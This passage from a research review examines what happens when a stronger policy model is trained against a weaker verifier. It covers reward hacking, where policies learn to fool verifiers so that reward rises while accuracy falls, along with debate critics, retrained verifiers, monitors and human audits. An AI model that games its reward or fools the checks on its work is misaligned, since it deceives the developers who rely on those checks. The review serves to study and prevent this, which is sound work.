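None of these studies measures a verifier's ability at each step and compares it with the verdict on that step. The closest is *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026), which defines the "recoverability" of a partial solution as the model's probability of completing it correctly, but there the same model writes and judges the steps. Setlur and colleagues measured a separate model's chance of success before and after each step, but they used those measurements to reward the policy, not to classify a verifier's mistakes.

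The direct experiment would run as follows:

1. Take solutions by a strong policy in which experts have labelled every step up to the first mistake.
2. For each of those steps, give the weaker verifier the problem and the steps before it, and let it finish the solution 32 times. The share of successful attempts is its ability at that point.
3. In a separate run, ask the verifier for its verdict on the step.
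4. Count right and wrong verdicts on steps where it usually succeeds and on steps where it rarely does, with correct and wrong steps in separate tables.

The experiment has to stop at the first mistake because every later step starts from a solution that is already wrong. If a PRM can't write solutions, the language model it was built from could generate the attempts instead. With 32 attempts per step, a 5% success rate would almost never look like a 50% one by chance. A hundred solutions with eight steps each would take 25,600 attempts, which is feasible for a small model.

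The labelled solutions are harder to get. Hard2Verify has step labels for solutions by frontier policies, but most of its problems have no short answer, so experts would also have to grade the verifier's own attempts. Most ProcessBench problems have short answers, but much weaker policies wrote the solutions. A new set would need expert labels on a frontier policy's solutions to problems with checkable answers, and those problems may now be too easy for the policy to make many mistakes.

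Finishing a solution also requires more than writing the next step. A verifier could write the second step correctly and still fail to finish because it gets the eighth wrong, and its success rate will tend to rise towards the end of a solution because fewer steps remain. Researchers would therefore have to compare steps at similar positions, or ask the verifier for only the next step and have experts grade it.

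Even if verifiers fail mainly on steps they could not have produced, this would not show that inability causes the failures, since those steps are probably also longer and less familiar. A follow-up could test this by showing the verifier a correct continuation and asking for its verdict again. If inability was the cause, this should fix many of the failures on steps beyond the verifier's ability and few of the others. If it fixed both kinds equally, the verifier probably hadn't done work it was capable of.

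A whole-solution version would need no new data, because Zhou and colleagues already have 64 attempts by each of their fifteen models at every problem, along with each model's verdicts on the others' solutions. They grouped the problems by solve rate across all the models. Regrouping each verifier's verdicts by how often that verifier solved the problem would produce the first real numbers for a table like the invented one above.

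## What happens when a stronger policy is trained against a weaker verifier?

A policy trained on a weaker verifier's scores can learn to earn higher scores without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In the experiment closest to this case, the policy's accuracy rose at first and then fell while its reward kept rising. The damage seems to depend more on how accurate the verifier is than on how much stronger the policy is, but no experiment has cleanly separated the two. Most of the evidence comes from verifiers that judge whole solutions rather than individual steps.

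### Why a fixed error rate understates the risk

Suppose a verifier rejects 95% of wrong solutions, and the policy is training on a problem it can't solve. GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of solutions to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If all eight solutions in a group are wrong, there is a 34% chance that the verifier accepts at least one. Only these accepted wrong solutions earn reward, so the policy learns to write more like them. The verifier's true negative rate on this problem then falls from 95% towards zero, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

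False rejections usually do less harm than false acceptances. A verifier that rejects 5% of correct solutions at random still rewards correct solutions more than wrong ones, so the policy learns a little more slowly but in the right direction. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that false acceptances teach the policy that flawed reasoning is fine, while false rejections only withhold reward from good answers. This slightly understates the harm of false rejections under GRPO, where a rejected solution falls below the group's average reward whenever the verifier accepts another one. A verifier that always rejects a certain sound method will steer the policy away from it. But the policy can often reach the answer by another method, whereas an accepted mistake keeps earning full reward.

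Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when accepted errors spread. They assume that the verifier never changes and accepts every correct solution, and they treat training as a smooth process without random noise. They divide the policy's solutions into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). The share of accepted solutions that are wrong, q, grows when

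(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

Each s is the direction of parameter change that makes that group of solutions more likely. The first term is positive if changes that favour correct solutions over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct solutions. When it is negative, it slows or reverses the spread of accepted errors. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so accepted errors tend to spread faster as they become more common.

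The share of accepted answers that are wrong at the start can determine whether accuracy improves or declines. In a simple simulation by Moya and colleagues, accuracy improved throughout when that share was 10%, improved and then declined when it was 30%, and declined from the beginning when it was half.

They also tested a language model with half a billion parameters on a task of replacing digits in a sequence, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers built the task so that accepted errors would be easy to learn, so the result shows how bad the outcome can get but doesn't measure what usually happens.

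### A small step verifier adds almost nothing

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, tested step-level rewards from verifiers of two sizes. They trained PRMs with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and used each to reward two 7B policies on about 10,000 competition problems. The table compares the results with training on correct final answers alone. The scores are final-answer accuracy, in percent:

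| Policy | Reward | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Final answers only | 73.6 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.5B PRM | 73.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7B PRM | 77.6 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Final answers only | 89.6 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.5B PRM | 90.4 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7B PRM | 93.8 | 51.5 |

Training with the 7B PRM raised both policies' MATH-500 scores by about 4 points over training on final answers alone. The 1.5B PRM, the only one smaller than the policies trained with it, raised them by 0.2 and 0.8 points, or one and four problems out of 500. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, it lowered one policy's score by almost 2 points.

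Even the small gains on MATH-500 may be noise. Zou and colleagues report two different scores for the second policy trained with the 7B PRM, 93.8 and 94.8. They also report two final-answer baselines for the first policy, 73.6 and 74.0, and training with the 1.5B PRM gave a score below the higher one. So there is no good evidence that training with the smaller verifier worked better than training without it, though it did little harm.

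It is also unclear how far the policies depended on the verifier. According to the main description of the method, the reward is

r = (1 − β) × final-answer reward + β × PRM score

where β sets the weight of the verifier. An appendix says instead that the PRM score replaces the final-answer reward. If the first description is right, true answers limited how far a policy could drift, and the experiment tested the small verifier as a supplement, not as the only source of reward.

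A verifier's training matters here as well as its size. In the same test, using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B improved MATH-500 results by 1.2 and 3.2 points over rewarding final answers alone, which was less than the gain from the 7B PRM that Zou and colleagues trained. Setlur and colleagues' results are more encouraging because their provers kept helping after the policy overtook them, but those provers rewarded progress rather than correctness.

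### The reward rises while accuracy falls

Zou and colleagues didn't track how often their verifiers accepted mistakes as training went on. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, but for whole solutions rather than individual steps. Their policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and their verifier was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training. The problems resembled those of the AIME competition. The verifier read each solution without a reference answer and judged whether the final answer was correct. It judged each solution eight times, and the policy's reward was the share of those verdicts that were "correct".

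Flash Lite, the verifier, could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that rate and soon passed it, so for most of training the verifier was both smaller than the policy and worse at solving the problems.

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the policy for correct answers. A weaker verifier can lift a policy above its own level, here by about 6 points. After the peak, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Kenton and colleagues also measured how well the verifier's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It declined steadily, and the verifier's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

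A developer without an answer key couldn't have known to stop training at the peak, because the reward doesn't show when accuracy peaks. The accuracy that training settles at may therefore matter more in practice than the peak.

### Help from a critic

Kenton and colleagues then also had the policy act as a critic, writing a short argument against each solution for the verifier to read. The critic gets a higher reward when the verifier rejects the solution. This raised peak accuracy to 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap between training with the verifier alone and training with true answers. Accuracy then stayed close to its peak instead of collapsing, and the verifier's verdicts remained informative for much longer.

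Slower learning may explain part of this stability. To keep training stable with two roles, the researchers cut the learning rate by a factor of four, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. They also had to cap the length of the critic's arguments, because in early runs without a cap, the critic soon won on almost every problem.

A critic helps some weak verifiers but not others. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming and logic tasks, without training any of them. In every pair, the verifier had a lower solve rate than the model that wrote the answers. Adding a critic cut false acceptances of whole answers by 7 to 10 percentage points in three pairs. It made no clear difference in the other two, because the critic was only about as good as the verifier at telling right answers from wrong ones.

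Kenton and colleagues also tested an even weaker verifier by stopping Flash Lite from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its output to fewer than 50 words. On its own, this verifier lost accuracy faster during training. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the policy reply to the critic slowed it further. With both, the policy became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal verifier and a critic. Letting the policy reply did not help when the verifier could reason normally.

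In another test, the researchers trained the critic with true labels, and it learned to classify solutions accurately. But when they rewarded it for convincing the fixed verifier of the truth, it improved only slowly because the verifier was the bottleneck.

None of these experiments used a step verifier. The team tried having the policy write its solutions in numbered steps, but accuracy peaked lower than it did without them and then fell quickly. The verifier still gave one verdict per solution, so this result is weak evidence about step-level rewards. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judging final answers may be harder than judging steps. A final-answer verifier that finds a flaw in the reasoning still has to work out the right answer to determine whether the policy's answer is wrong, while a step verifier could stop at the flaw.

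### Twelve pairings of policy and verifier

Weakening Flash Lite made it less accurate and widened the gap between it and the policy, so the experiment can't show which caused the faster decline. Haosen Wang (2026) tried to separate these two effects in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using twelve pairings of policy and verifier on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of held-out problems before training against the verifiers. The eight verifiers had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and judged whole solutions by answering "yes" or "no" without reasoning first.

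Wang measured each verifier's starting accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). A fixed cut-off then turned scores into verdicts, set so that the verifier accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start. These are the results for the Qwen verifiers, in percent except for the AUC:

| Verifier | Policy | AUC at start | Wrong solutions accepted, before → after | Policy's accuracy, before → after |
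|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 44.9 → 99 | 33 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 26.5 → 86 | 33 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16.1 → 47 | 33 → 33 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 54.7 → 99 | 61 → 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 55.5 → 98 | 61 → 43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 35.9 → 78 | 61 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 21.8 → 54 | 61 → 61 |

Even the best verifier's false acceptance rate more than doubled during training. A developer who tested the 7B verifier before training would have expected it to reject 84% of the smaller policy's wrong solutions, but by the end it rejected about half. The weakest verifiers accepted almost every wrong solution.

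Unlike Kenton and colleagues, Wang found no clear gain in accuracy at any point in training, in any of the twelve pairings. Rewarding correct answers raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by about 5 points, so for at least that policy, the verifiers were the reason accuracy stayed flat. Wang's verifiers couldn't reason before answering, which may explain some of the contrast with Flash Lite.

To compare how deeply the policies exploited different verifiers, Wang calculated

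fraction fooled = (false acceptance rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate)

A fraction fooled of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the verifier has come to accept every wrong solution. The fraction was lower for verifiers that were more accurate at the start (rank correlation −0.69). The capability gap had no clear effect (correlation −0.30, 95% interval −0.80 to 0.34).

One comparison is direct evidence against the gap as an explanation. Wang defines the gap as logit(verifier's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), so a larger gap favors the verifier. The gap was 2.40 for the 3B verifier and 0.5B policy, and 1.49 for the 7B verifier and 1.5B policy. If a larger gap made a verifier harder to fool, the 3B verifier should have taken longer to fool. Instead, it was fooled 3.5 times sooner than the 7B verifier, measured by when the policy had fooled it on half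 of the wrong solutions it had been rejecting. The final fraction fooled was 0.82 for the 3B verifier and 0.41 for the 7B verifier.

These results are limited evidence about weaker verifiers, however, because eleven of the twelve pairings used a verifier at least as large as the policy. The exception paired Qwen3-0.6B with the 1.5B policy, and the two models solve nearly the same share of problems (58.5% and 61%). Qwen3-0.6B did about as badly as Qwen2.5-1.5B, which started with similar accuracy. But both verifiers ended up accepting almost every wrong solution, so the smaller one could hardly have done worse.

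Wang's statistics don't settle the matter either, because twelve pairings were too few to show that accuracy predicts exploitation better than the gap does. The two measures also overlap, since the verifier's AUC is part of the gap.

### The same verifier with larger policies

A simpler way to test the effect of distance is to keep the verifier and make the policy larger. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did this before reasoning models existed. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate a 6-billion-parameter "gold" model, which stood in for human preferences between answers to general instructions. Then they optimized policies against the imitations and scored the results with the gold model. In reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

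R = d × (α − β × ln d)

where d measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence). The gold score rises, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and then falls. The constant α was nearly the same for all sizes of reward model, so larger reward models did better through a smaller β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the score peaks at d = 4.5. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak to d = 10.3 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training before the true score turns down.

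Gao and colleagues also trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, about 100 and 500 times the size of their 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score, which measures exploitation, was also nearly the same for both. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Two policy sizes are too few to rule out an effect, and these reward models scored preferences between answers rather than the correctness of steps. Still, if the main danger were that the reward model is far weaker than the policy, exploitation should have been noticeably worse with a policy five times larger.

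*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found much the same on medical and science questions. Its policies earned reward for meeting a list of criteria for each question, so each verdict concerns a single criterion, not a step or a whole answer. On a 7B policy's answers before training, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on about 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier, gpt-oss-120B, agreed with the panel on about 92% in each domain.

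Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of a verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier lost a quarter of its gain after its peak, while the policy trained with the strong verifier kept nearly all of its gain.

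The researchers repeated the medical experiment with the weak verifier and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. For all three policy sizes, including the original, the share of wrong credits started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The panel judged the larger policies' answers to be better, but these policies didn't exploit the verifier more. Each setting had only one training run, and the panel's judgments are imperfect.

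A verifier can also reward the wrong thing even when it applies its criteria well. Panel members who used the criteria preferred the medical answers of the policy trained with the strong verifier on 85.8% of questions. When they judged without the criteria, they preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate, and the criteria mostly rewarded what an answer included. Step verifiers could have a similar problem, since a solution can contain many correct steps that bring it no closer to the answer.

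### Accuracy or distance?

Experiments that change only the policy's size are evidence against the distance between policy and verifier being the main limit, and experiments that change the verifier are consistent with its accuracy being the limit. But a verifier's accuracy depends partly on the policy it checks. Zhou and colleagues found that the same verifier rejects a smaller share of wrong solutions when a stronger policy writes them, so a greater distance could still hurt training by lowering the verifier's accuracy.

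Wang's own figures fit this. All four verifiers that judged both policies had a lower AUC on the stronger policy's solutions before training began. AUC fell by 0.012 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.036 for Qwen2.5-3B and over 0.06 for the two least accurate verifiers. If that pattern continued with much stronger policies, a verifier that does well enough on a benchmark could be a poor one for the policy it has to train. The most useful figure would be its accuracy on that policy's solutions.

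Starting accuracy doesn't fully predict the fraction fooled either. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B had almost the same AUC on the 1.5B policy's solutions, but the fraction fooled was 0.98 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.80 for Llama-3.2-3B. Among 7B to 8B verifiers rewarding the 0.5B policy, the fraction ranged from 0.37 for Qwen2.5 to 0.85 for OLMo-2. Wang notes that other researchers have seen policies exploit more accurate verifiers, especially fine-tuned ones, so the link with accuracy may hold only for models not specifically trained as verifiers.

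A decisive experiment would compare verifiers that start out equally accurate on their policy's solutions but whose solve rates fall below the policy's by different amounts. If the verifiers with the largest gaps failed sooner during training, the gap would matter apart from starting accuracy. If all of them stayed equally reliable, starting accuracy would be the limiting factor. Wang recorded solve rates for only two of the verifiers, and none of the other studies matched verifiers in this way.

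### Updating the verifier as the policy improves

A developer could try to keep the verifier accurate on the policy's current solutions by retraining it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that both writes and checks mathematical proofs. Training alternates between improving the model as a verifier and using the improved verifier to train it as a proof writer. As the proofs get harder to check, the verifier uses more compute on them, and its conclusions become labels for its next round of training, with no human annotation. Another stage, meta-verification, checks the flaws that the verifier reports and removes most of the invented ones.

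Each round can require more verification than the last. Suppose one check finds the flaw in a typical wrong proof 40% of the time. Five independent checks then find it 92% of the time. If the policy improves until one check finds the flaw only 10% of the time, it takes 22 checks to reach 90%. The extra checks also produce more baseless objections, which increases the amount of meta-verification needed.

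This approach avoids the problem of a weaker verifier instead of solving it, because the verifier improves along with the policy. It also makes the verifier less independent of the policy, and models in Lu and colleagues' experiments gained least from checking their own work.

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor that relies on the training record alone can reliably detect when a fixed verifier starts to fail. The record contains the solutions, the verdicts and everything computed from them, and it would look the same whether or not the accepted solutions were correct.

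A monitor can still work in practice if it is based on a good assumption about what correct answers look like. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer questions while it could see the criteria, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without them. When the policy was trained against the weak verifier, this likelihood stopped rising at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, although the training reward was still climbing. This monitor works only if showing the policy the criteria improves its answers, and a step verifier has no list of criteria to show it.

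The more dependable remedy is to have people check a sample of the accepted solutions. When Moya and colleagues added correct labels for a quarter of the accepted answers in their digit task, and adjusted training to discourage the errors those labels revealed, accuracy reached 95.2% instead of 2.2%. Labels for hard proofs take much longer to produce. Hard2Verify's annotators needed 90 minutes for each one. One of Wang's small training runs produces 9,600 solutions in 150 steps. If those were Olympiad proofs, and the verifier accepted half of them, having experts audit a quarter of the accepted proofs at that rate would take 1,800 hours.
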